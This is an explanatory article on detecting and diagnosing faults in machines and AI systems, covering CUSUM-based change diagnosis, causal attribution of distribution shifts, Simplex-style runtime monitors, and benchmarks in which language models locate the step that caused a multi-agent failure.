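The delay is 460 metres partly because the monitor must be about as sure of its diagnosis as of its alarm. In work from 2000, Nikiforov set a separate tolerance, β, for wrong diagnoses. The delay is then the larger of two terms: ln γ divided by the smallest divergence between a fault and normal operation, and ln(1/β) divided by the smallest divergence between two faults. For the tyres, accepting a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis cuts the delay to about 230 metres. Accepting 10% cuts it to roughly 115 metres, though the formula is less reliable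 for such a loose tolerance. A mechanic could also guess early by averaging 18 readings taken after the fault began and choosing the fault with the closer mean. This guess would be wrong about a third of the time, which may be acceptable if a mistake only means a wasted trip to the workshop.

The 1995 criterion limits wrong diagnoses only if the fault is present from the first reading, a weakness Nikiforov acknowledges. Warner and Fellouris (2022), in *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum*, trace the problem to readings from before the fault. The Matrix CuSum, an established method, keeps a separate total for each comparison between two faults. When it compares A (a worn tyre) with B (a soft tyre), a reading x adds 0.22 − 0.2x to the evidence for A. Healthy readings average 0, which is closer to the worn tyre's average of 1 than to the soft tyre's 1.2, so each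 healthy metre adds 0.22 on average to the evidence for a worn tyre. When the tyre later goes soft, each metre removes only 0.02 on average, so it takes eleven metres to cancel one healthy metre. If the tyre goes soft after 1,000 healthy metres, the first alarm will almost certainly come promptly and name the wrong fault.

Warner and Fellouris fix this by restarting the comparison whenever the ordinary CUSUM total for the fault in question returns to zero. In their simulations of two data channels that could fail separately or together, the Matrix CuSum's worst-case probability of naming the wrong fault was very close to 1, even with long detection delays. With their modification, that probability was not much above 0.2, even with little extra delay.

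### When the name comes with the alarm

The robot might instead have an independent sensor on each wheel, with only one wheel likely to fail at a time. The min-CuSum method runs a separate CUSUM on each sensor's data and names the wheel whose CUSUM first reaches the threshold. Warner and Fellouris (2023), in *Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum*, prove that in this setting the method is as fast, to a first approximation, as the best possible detector that only signals a failure without naming the wheel. The proof requires the tolerance for false alarms to shrink sufficiently faster than the tolerance for naming the wrong wheel.

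Identifying the faulty wheel takes little extra data here because two different wheel faults differ more from each other than either does from normal. A fault that raises the first wheel's average from 0 to 1 differs from normal in one channel, which gives a divergence of 0.5. It differs from the same fault in the second wheel in two channels, which gives a divergence of 1. For three wheels and γ = 10,000, the leading term in Warner and Fellouris's upper bound on the chance of naming the wrong wheel is about 0.2%.

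Adding possible causes requires little extra data. The threshold rises by the logarithm of the number of channels, so finding the faulty channel among a hundred takes about 28 readings, compared with 18 when there is only one channel. *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (2025) finds the same logarithmic dependence for a related algorithm. The tyre example had only two possible causes, but separating them took 460 readings because they looked alike in the data.

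The advantage shrinks if several channels can fail at once. Warner and Fellouris simulated three channels with a fault in the first two. As data accumulated, they also increasingly favored the hypothesis that only the second channel had failed over the hypothesis of normal operation, because the second channel was one of the two that had failed. Of the three wrong answers Warner and Fellouris tracked separately, this was the most frequent.

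### Causes that more of the same data cannot separate

Engineers seldom know the distributions exactly. *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (2020) replaces each known distribution with a set of possible ones and minimises the worst delay across the sets. Suppose a worn tyre could produce any average residual from 0.95 to 1.05, and a soft tyre any from 1.15 to 1.25. The closest two averages are 0.1 apart, so their divergence is 0.005 and Nikiforov's formula gives a delay of about 1,840 metres. If the two ranges touched, the smallest divergence would be zero and the formula would give no finite delay.

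The divergence can be zero even when engineers know every number in the system, if the log leaves something out. Suppose a vision system mislabels 2% of day images and 32% of night images, and 10% of its images are taken at night. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. Staff check each label afterwards and record only whether it was right.

The error rate then rises to 8%. One explanation is that the share of night images has doubled to 20%, since 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 32% = 8%. Another is that the system's error rate on night images has risen to 62%, since 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 62% = 8%. Intermediate explanations also fit, such as 15% night images with a 42% error rate on them. If errors occur independently, every entry in the record has an 8% chance of being an error under each explanation. The divergence from the old 5% rate is about 0.008, so with γ = 10,000 a CUSUM needs about 1,140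 images to detect the rise. The divergence between the explanations is zero, so a million more entries would establish the 8% rate very precisely but would not favour any of them.

Recording the time of day reverses the order of difficulty.

| Comparison, with time of day recorded | Divergence per image | Images needed at γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More night images against normal | 0.044 | 207 |
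| Worse night performance against normal | 0.019 | 487 |
| More night images against worse night performance | 0.081 | 113 |
| Worse night performance against more night images | 0.056 | 166 |

The third and fourth rows differ because the divergence depends on which distribution is the true one. In both rows, adding the missing column to the log puts the two explanations further from each other than from normal operation, so a monitor with enough data to raise the alarm usually has enough to choose between them.

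Satellite navigation, Nikiforov's main application, raises a similar problem. A receiver has to work out four unknowns (its three coordinates and its clock error), so measurements from five satellites leave only one independent check. A fault of unknown size in any of the five changes the result of that check, so the receiver can detect the fault but cannot attribute it to a satellite. Watching the same five for longer helps only to the extent that their positions change. A sixth satellite provides a second check, and the pattern across the two checks can identify the faulty satellite. Nikiforov adds that aviation rules limit the probability that a system misses a fault within a given time. If diagnosis takes longer than that, the system has to raise the alarm before it has identified the faulty satellite.

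Active fault diagnosis, which changes the system's inputs, can also increase a divergence. *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (2025) studies how to choose such interventions to detect a causal change. Its lower bound on the detection delay is inversely proportional to the maximum divergence between readings from before and after the change. By the same logic, if a heavy load squashed a soft tyre more than a worn one and widened the gap between their averages from 0.2 to 0.4, the divergence would quadruple and the distance would fall from 460 metres to 115.

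### Attributing a change to a mechanism

Once the log contains the right variables, someone still has to work out which of them is responsible. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. They factor the joint distribution of all the variables into one term for each:

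P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ)

Here PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of Xⱼ, and P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ) is the causal mechanism of Xⱼ. The vision system's causal graph has one arrow, from time of day to error. Its two mechanisms are the share of night images and the error rate for each time of day.

The divergence between the old and new joint distributions is a sum with one term per mechanism, and the term for an unchanged mechanism is zero. Attributing a change in a single outcome, such as the overall error rate, is harder. Budhathoki and colleagues replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and record how much the outcome changes at each step. Suppose both faults occurred, so that 20% of images are now taken at night and the system errs on 62% of them. The overall error rate then rises by nine percentage points to 14%.

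| Order of replacement | Rise from the share of night images | Rise from night performance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of night images first | 3 points (5% to 8%) | 6 points (8% to 14%) |
| Night performance first | 6 points (8% to 14%) | 3 points (5% to 8%) |
| Average of both orders | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |

The average over all orders is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It does not depend on which mechanism the analyst replaces first. But three of the nine points arise only because both changes happened together, and the rule splits them equally based on its definition of fairness, not on evidence about the system. Computing the values exactly can require trying every subset of mechanisms, and the number of subsets doubles with each added mechanism, although efficient approximations exist.

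This kind of diagnosis also has less data for each estimate than detection does. In a sample of 1,000 images, the standard error of a 5% overall error rate is about 0.7 percentage points. Only about 100 of those images were taken at night, so the standard error of the 32% night error rate is about 4.7 points.

The method's most demanding requirement is that the graph be correct and stay the same while the mechanisms change. Suppose an engineer drew the arrow backwards, from error to time of day. With only two variables, a graph with either arrow can fit the same data, so the log would not reveal the mistake. If the share of night images then doubled and nothing else changed, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 8%, and the share of errors that come from the night would rise from 64% to 80%. In the reversed graph, these two quantities belong to different mechanisms, so the analysis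 would report two changes instead of one.

A missing variable can also mislead. If a foggy autumn pushed night errors up to 62% and nobody recorded fog, the analysis would attribute the rise to the mechanism linking time of day to errors. That is correct for the variables in the graph, but an engineer might conclude that the software had deteriorated and retrain it unnecessarily. If the graph included fog, the analysis would attribute the rise to the change in weather. Budhathoki and colleagues also exclude changes that do not come from replacing separate mechanisms, such as adversarial manipulation.

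Later work applies the method more widely but still depends on the graph. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) uses a causal map of a machine learning system and compares a current window of data, such as this week's, with a reference window. It distinguishes changes in a variable that has no causes on the map from changes in how a variable responds to its causes. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) learns the graph from data, fits one model to a system's source state and another to its target state, and ranks the mechanisms that explain the difference. An expert doesn't have to draw the graph, but any wrong arrow in the learned graph will carry over into the ranking.

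### Limits on detection

The CUSUM calculations assumed that engineers know how normal readings behave. A detector for unfamiliar images has to learn this from examples, which machine learning researchers call out-of-distribution detection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) uses the "probably approximately correct" framework to prove that in some scenarios no algorithm can come close to the best possible detector, however much data it has. Some conditions of these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and Fang also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning to be possible in several practical scenarios.

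Training data can fail to show whether a new condition is abnormal. Suppose a robot's 1,000 training images contain no snow. Snow may be outside the robot's normal conditions, in which case the detector should flag it. Or it may be an ordinary condition that appears in one image in 2,000, which a sample of 1,000 would miss about 61% of the time. The training set may be the same in both cases, but flagging snow is a false alarm only in the second.

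Collecting 20,000 images would almost certainly resolve this, but some other ordinary condition might appear once in a million images. No single sample size is large enough for every possible condition, because the size needed depends on how rare the condition is. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, draw a similar distinction between uniform learnability, where one sample size must work for every case in a class, and non-uniform learnability, where the size may depend on the case. They describe earlier theoretical results as highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice, and show that several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard.

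Even with perfect knowledge of normal operation, a monitor can miss a large change that its score doesn't measure. Suppose an electrical fault makes the robot's residuals alternate exactly between +1 and −1. Their average is still 0 and their variance is still 1. The CUSUM total for a worn tyre alternates between 0.5 and 0 and never approaches the alarm threshold of 9.21. Diagnosing this silent failure would be easier than detecting it, because anyone who saw a plot of the readings would immediately notice the pattern and probably suspect the electronics.

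A general rule of information theory is that reducing an input to a score can never increase the divergence between normal and abnormal inputs, and may reduce it to zero. Leaving the time of day out of the vision system's log removed the difference between two causes in the same way. Engineers can add further tests, such as one that compares each residual with the one before. Running a hundred CUSUMs side by side at the same false-alarm limit would delay the alarm for a worn tyre only from about 18 metres to 28, but the engineers would have to anticipate each kind of change.

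## Engineering prototypes: monitors that watch a decision-making system

An engineer who adds a monitor to a machine has to decide how much the monitor should diagnose before it responds. It can respond to the alarm alone, first estimate the type of failure, or try to identify the faulty subsystem. More diagnosis allows a better-chosen response but requires more knowledge of how the machine can fail.

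### Switching before recovery becomes impossible

The Simplex architecture does not need to find the cause of an error. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify fully, with a simple controller that engineers trust. A monitor called the decision module passes on the complex controller's commands until the machine comes close to a state from which the simple controller could no longer recover it, and then switches to the simple controller.

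*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early version of the Simplex architecture, meant to let factories install new control software without stopping production. It defines a machine's safety margin as the shortest distance between its normal operating states and any state that involves damage or injury. For someone walking near a cliff, this is the distance to the edge. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) adds the idea of a recoverable state, which is a state from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

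Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its simple controller can only brake. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 5 m/s². The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/2a = 15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 3 + 22.5 = 25.5 metres

The decision module must therefore switch by the time the gap falls to 25.5 metres. This distance is the same whether the complex controller has mistaken the obstacle for a shadow or its software has frozen, because the formula contains only speed, delay and braking power.

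In practice the module checks the gap at intervals, so it must leave extra distance. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the complex controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the car could travel another 1.5 metres and reach 15.2 m/s, from which it needs 26.1 metres to stop. The module should then switch at about 27.7 metres. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) accounts for the interval by predicting the state one step ahead and switching if the prediction lies outside the safe set.

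Simplex doesn't need to detect errors in the complex controller's commands. Sha points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it may be impossible to determine whether a control command is correct. Executing the command is still safe if the resulting state stays within the stability margin, so the module rejects commands that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. A controller that made a car wander around its lane would never trigger a switch as long as the car remained recoverable.

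When a program can check correctness with little computation, the same arrangement gives a stronger guarantee. Sha's example is a fast but unverified sorting program with a slow, verified one as its backup. A guard lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is out of order, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the job, so the list is sorted correctly even if nobody finds the bug in the fast program. Checking 1,000 items takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program, a bubble sort, may need 499,500 to sort them.

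Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on a personal computer controlling an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. They invited audience members to change the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it, though they do not say how many trials they ran. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller has a simpler backup based on control laws from the Boeing 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions in which the backup can stabilise it.

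*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proves that if the decision module is correct, a system that starts with a permanently safe sequence of commands stays safe whatever the advanced controller does. The paper also notes that a module could achieve this safety trivially by rejecting every new command, so a useful module must also leave a good controller in charge. A second theorem guarantees this when the controller's commands are always recoverable and the other components are optimal, but real components are rarely optimal.

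Most of the engineering effort therefore goes into working out the set of recoverable states. The module switches too late if engineers overestimate this set, and interrupts a controller that was operating safely if they underestimate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule is limited by how engineers characterise this set.

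The module also has to decide when to hand control back to the complex controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* uses an average dwell time, a minimum average interval between switches, so that the machine stabilises under the simple controller first. But waiting does not repair the complex controller. If it still cannot detect the obstacle, the module will have to switch again, and only a diagnosis could show in advance that handing control back would fail.

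### Matching a surprise to a type of failure

In *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, Schmill, Oates and colleagues observe that people often notice a system's failures easily while the system itself continues as before. They attribute this to people's explicit expectations about what the system should be doing. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis propose a remedy called the metacognitive loop, in which a system notes that something is wrong, assesses the anomaly and guides a solution into place.

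Cox and Perlis, in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, explain how this works:

1. **Note.** The monitor compares the host system's behaviour and sensor readings with its expectations. A violated expectation produces an "indication", such as "moved less far than predicted".
2. **Assess.** Links lead from indications to general types of failure, which represent underlying causes. The monitor treats the links as a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by conditional probabilities, and calculates how likely each type of failure is.
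3. **Guide.** Further links lead from failures to responses, each with a cost. The monitor picks the response with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the delivery robot from the hospital corridor moves 0.6 metres instead of 1. The monitor assigns a probability of 60% to wheel slip, 30% to a badly calibrated camera and 10% to a wrong map. A successful recovery is worth 100 points.

| Response | Failures it would fix | Cost | Expected utility |
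|---|---|---|---|
| Drive more slowly | Wheel slip | 5 | 60 − 5 = 55 |
| Recalibrate the camera | Bad calibration | 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Call a technician | All of them | 50 | 100 − 50 = 50 |

The robot slows down. If the probability of slip were below 55%, calling a technician would be better, because it is costly but works for every cause. Such a response becomes more attractive as the diagnosis becomes less certain. The diagnosis only has to be good enough to rank the responses, so the robot doesn't need to distinguish between causes that call for the same response.

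The loop depends on short lists of failures and responses. Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues argue in *The Metacognitive Loop* that designers cannot prepare a fix for every situation, but that a finite set of strategies for handling anomalies is enough. General categories are more likely to fit an unforeseen fault, but they make the response less specific.

The published tests are encouraging but don't show how much the assessment step contributes. *The metacognitive loop I* reports that in several experiments metacognitive monitoring helped reinforcement learners (programs that learn from rewards) cope with unexpected changes. *Toward Domain Neutral Human Level Metacognition* applies the loop's categories to a simulated autonomous vehicle. Cox and Perlis write that the loop has been effective in numerous domains, but their short article gives no figures. Better performance after a change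 doesn't prove that the monitor identified the cause, since a learner that relearned from scratch after every surprise might also recover.

The benefit of diagnosis is easier to measure in a self-driving car system that Svegliato, Wray and colleagues designed in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*. The car maintains a probability for each of several exceptions to normal driving. When an exception seems likely enough, the car suspends its navigation program and runs a handler designed for that exception. If it is uncertain, it can wait or edge forward to gather information. If no handler fits, it asks the driver to take over.

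The simulated route had 12 obstacles: three that never moved (static), three that stopped and started (dynamic), three that behaved unpredictably (erratic) and three that the car could not recognise. A collision or an endless wait counted as an incident.

| Handlers available | Incidents | Time under automatic control | Transfers to the driver | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
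| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
| Driver, static | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| Driver, static, dynamic | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
| Driver, static, dynamic, erratic | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

Asking the driver for help eliminated all 12 incidents without the car needing to know what kind of obstacle it had met. Recognising the obstacles then cut the route time by 20% and the number of transfers of control to the driver by three quarters. In this test, detection prevented the incidents, while diagnosis made the car faster and less dependent on the driver. But Svegliato and colleagues assume that the driver can handle any exception, so asking for help could not fail. They also ran the full system on a real car, with one obstacle of each recognised type.

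### Monitors that give reasons

A car's camera software and its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may disagree about what is ahead. In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) designed a system to determine which to discount. Each subsystem has a monitor that translates the subsystem's output into a simple description, checks the description against common-sense rules and gives reasons for judging it reasonable or unreasonable. An explanation synthesiser then compares the reasons from all the monitors.

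The synthesiser resolves conflicts with a ranked list of priorities: passenger safety, the passenger's sense of safety, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. Under its rules, a large moving object near the car is a threat, and the passenger is safe only if there are no threats and the car keeps a steady speed and direction.

One test in Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* simulated the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. The vision system's label for the pedestrian switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The vision monitor flagged this as unreasonable, while the lidar monitor reported a large moving object and classed that as reasonable. The synthesiser discounted the vision system, accepted the lidar's report and recommended that the car "veer and slow down". Gilpin repeated the simulation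 three times to check that the results were consistent.

This is weak evidence that the system could diagnose a new failure. Gilpin wrote the rules by hand and already knew how the crash had happened. The simulator could not show a pedestrian walking with a bicycle, so she adjusted the lidar data manually, and she entered the changing vision labels herself. The priority list also ranks reports by the danger they describe, not by how likely they are to be true. If the lidar had picked up a false reflection, a similar rule could have made the car swerve to avoid an object that wasn't there.

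A larger test used 18,538 labelled objects from real driving data. Gilpin altered half the objects in each frame, either by giving them the wrong label or changing their size by up to two standard deviations. The percentages below are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every error from every monitor | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
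| Give priority to safety | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Comparing the monitors' reasons improved detection. Some of the remaining misses may be harmless, because the random size changes could be close to zero. Gilpin reports that both kinds of mistake almost disappeared when the changes were much larger.

The figures measure whether the system detected an error, not whether its explanation was right. In one example, Gilpin relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, and the system reported that the cone was too tall. It had detected a real contradiction between the label and the height, but it identified the height as the error when the label was wrong. The logicians' circuit likewise could not show whether the adder or the multiplier had failed. An engineer reading the system's explanation would probably guess that the label was wrong, but a program that took it literally would change the height.

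### Checking one layer from another

A monitor can detect some errors only by checking a longer stretch of activity. *A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots* (Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a monitor and a diagnostic program on each of three layers of a robot's software. The bottom layer carries out basic skills such as navigation, the middle layer arranges them into tasks, and the top layer plans.

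Suppose a robot drops a workpiece that it has to insert into a machine, and its sensors don't register the drop. The bottom layer reports success, and the top layer detects the problem only when the machine fails to process the missing piece. The top layer then searches for a different history that fits its observations, such as "the robot dropped the piece", by replacing an action with a faulty version or adding an outside event. This search takes a lot of computing and covers only the faults and events that engineers have modelled.

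This robot needs a diagnosis because it cannot plan its next action without knowing where the workpiece is. With only an alarm, it could stop safely but would still have an inaccurate picture of the world. Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues used the system in a robot competition that simulates factory logistics. They report that it always left some way to recover, but uncertainty about the state of the robot and its surroundings forced them to use aggressive recovery strategies, which could discard useful progress. Their system is a proof of concept, and they give no success rates.

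### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor helps most when it fails in different circumstances from the primary system. Suppose the primary system overlooks one hazard in 1,000 and the monitor overlooks one in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook the same hazard only once in 100,000. But suppose a tenth of the primary system's mistakes come from a dirty camera lens, and the monitor uses the same camera. Both will then overlook the same hazard in 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) of cases, or about one in 9,200. Even a perfect monitoring program could only reduce this to one in 10,000, because no program can recover what the lens has hidden. Similarly, two neural networks trained on the same pictures can both miss hazards in snow if none of the pictures contain it.

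Simplex can also fail when a measurement is wrong, because Sha and colleagues assume that the sensors can determine the machine's state. If the car's sensor overestimates the gap by 5 metres, the decision module will brake at a true distance of 20.5 metres instead of 25.5, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The module will have followed its rule perfectly, with no sign of a problem until the impact.

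A monitor may also watch the wrong part of the system. The Stuxnet malware reprogrammed industrial controllers. An attacker who does this may control a machine for some time before its physical behaviour looks dangerous. *S3A* (2012) therefore extends the decision module to check the computer's state as well as the machine's.

The monitor itself can fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees safety only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle, and that an operating system fault can crash either one. *S3A* describes a version that puts both on a separate chip, which protects them from such a crash but not from a mistake in the switching rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches, one that demands heavy verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic,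 and another that makes no assumptions about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* avoids relying on the backup by having the decision module check the command sequences, which makes the module's correctness even more important.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose one step in 10,000 is faulty, and the monitor detects 99% of faulty steps but also raises an alarm on 1% of sound ones. Over a million steps:

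| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 99 |
| Sound | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are genuine. Anyone who investigates an alarm therefore also has to consider that nothing is wrong, which is the case about 99% of the time.

This problem is hard to see in a test with many planted errors. When half of the objects were scrambled, Gilpin's best method missed about 3.4% of the errors and raised an alarm on about 9.6% of the unscrambled objects, so 91% of its alarms were right. At the same rates, if one object in 10,000 were scrambled, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be right.

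Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few faults. Detecting all 100 faulty steps instead of 99 would barely change the share of alarms that are genuine, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. Adding a second monitor with the same accuracy, and acting only when both raise an alarm, could achieve nearly the same result if their errors were independent. The pair would miss about two faults in 100 instead of one. If a fault persists, a single monitor can also combine evidence over several steps, as CUSUM does.

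How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each alarm. If the robot takes one step per second and stops for ten seconds after every alarm, false alarms will add about 28 hours to every 278 hours of work. A hospital might accept that delay, but it would be much less likely to accept 10,000 visits from a technician to find 99 faults.

### When a fallback works without a diagnosis

A fallback can work without a diagnosis if the same action is safe for every likely cause and the machine can still carry it out. For example, when a spacecraft's onboard software detects a serious problem, it typically enters a safe mode in which it turns off the scientific instruments, points the solar panels at the Sun, keeps a radio link open and waits for instructions. A spacecraft coasting between planets usually has nothing urgent to do, and it needs power and communications whatever has gone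 wrong. Engineers on Earth can then take hours or days to find the cause.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so nobody on Earth could have intervened in time to protect it. The mission team traced the problem to a timing conflict between two jobs on the main computer, and the probe resumed its scientific work on 7 July.

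Waiting is unsafe at some points in a mission. If a spacecraft stops its engine partway through the burn that puts it into orbit, it may fly past the planet. Engineers therefore often program it to continue through faults during such manoeuvres, or to restart the burn on backup equipment. Aircraft cannot stop and wait either. The automatic ground collision avoidance system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* falls back on a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft flying.

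When different causes need different responses, the monitor has to do some diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis can make matters worse, as when a robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped beneath it. A fallback can also depend on the part that has failed. Simplex's guarantee covers faults in the complex controller, but the simple controller uses the same brakes. If a fault reduces the car's maximum deceleration from 5 m/s² to 3 m/s², the car needs 40.5 metres to stop. If the decision module still switches at 25.5 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s. Switching earlier could prevent that collision, but no switching distance is long enough if the brakes fail completely.

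The module can adjust to weak braking without identifying the cause. It could compare the braking it commands with the deceleration it measures each time the car slows down, and move the switching point to 40.5 metres once the measurements show 3 m/s². A wet road or worn brake pads could produce that reading, and the same adjustment would work for both. The module would need a different fallback, such as the parking brake, only if the measured deceleration were close to zero.

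## Experiments with AI agents: finding the step that caused a failure

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) chooses each action and carries it out with tools such as a web browser. Several agents can share a task by sending each other messages. The software logs every message and action as a numbered step, so when a run fails, an engineer can search the log for the step that caused the failure.

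*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a system had to count the films that two top-ten rankings had in common. It answered five, but the correct answer was six. Comparing those two numbers is enough to detect the error, but finding the cause requires reading the log. At step 12, the WebSurfer agent retrieved a table that ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth, just above *Wonder Woman 1984*. At step 16, the Assistant agent counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. Step 19 only reported the resulting count, so step 16 was the decisive one.

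Researchers call the search for the step that caused a failure "failure attribution". They give a language model the log of a run they know failed and ask it to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. These experiments measure diagnosis alone, unlike tests that mix failed and successful runs, so they can show whether diagnosis stays hard once somebody else has detected the error. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains why diagnosis might stay hard. A traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can carry on after a bad decision whose consequences appear many steps later.

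### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, formulated the task and published a benchmark for it, Who&When, with 184 failed attempts to answer questions that require web searches, files or calculations. Of these attempts, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and are 5 to 10 steps long. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, and are up to 130 steps long.

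The benchmark defines the decisive step by a thought experiment. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step t, and let τ′ be the run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted accordingly. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the correct answer.

Three experts labelled the runs by reading the logs and checking web pages that the agents had used. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those until they agreed.

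Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. "All-at-once" shows the model the whole log and asks which agent and step caused the failure. "Step-by-step" reveals the log gradually and stops at the first step the model judges wrong. "Binary search" asks which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left. The table averages the results from prompts that included the correct answer to the question and prompts that didn't.

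| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Step-by-step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

The paper's headline figures are 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step, but they come from different methods. The first is the all-at-once average over short and long logs, and the second is the step-by-step average. The random baseline for short logs looks too high, because a uniform guess among nine steps would be right only about 11% of the time. All-at-once prompting was therefore about as accurate as guessing on those logs, not worse.

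Step-by-step prompting becomes less reliable on longer logs because the model has more chances to raise a false alarm before it reaches the error. If the model wrongly objects to one sound step in ten, it will reach an error at step 5 without a false alarm 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but an error at step 30 only 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). The step-by-step prompt also describes the conversation as ongoing and does not mention that the run failed, so the model still has to do some detection. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

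Step accuracy on the long logs rose from 7.9% to 12.3% when the model first named an agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps, but this took almost nine times as much text as all-at-once prompting. Zhang and colleagues also found that the methods were more useful in aggregate. All three correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One, which could help a developer decide where to start even if many of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

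### Newer models on the same benchmark

Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent proprietary models and seven small open ones on Who&When. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Step, short logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs |
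|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.79% | 35.71% | 66.67% | 82.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.03% | 39.29% | 61.90% | 78.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.86% | 28.57% | 57.14% | 67.86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.38% | 35.71% | 65.08% | 67.86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.79% | 25.00% | 61.90% | 57.14% |
| Seven small open models | 8–22% | 0–11% | 24–41% | 18–61% |

On short logs, the best models now find the labelled step about half the time, compared with about a fifth for GPT-4o. On long logs, the highest-scoring model finds it in only 11 of 28 cases.

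Judging by the percentages, the test sets had about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol found the step that caused the failure in 7 of the 28 long logs, Opus 5 in 10 and the older Opus 4.8 in 11. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 28 is about 21% to 54%, so the scores are too imprecise to rank the models. All five models scored lower on long logs than on short ones, but they were tested on the same 28 long logs, which may be hard for reasons other than length.

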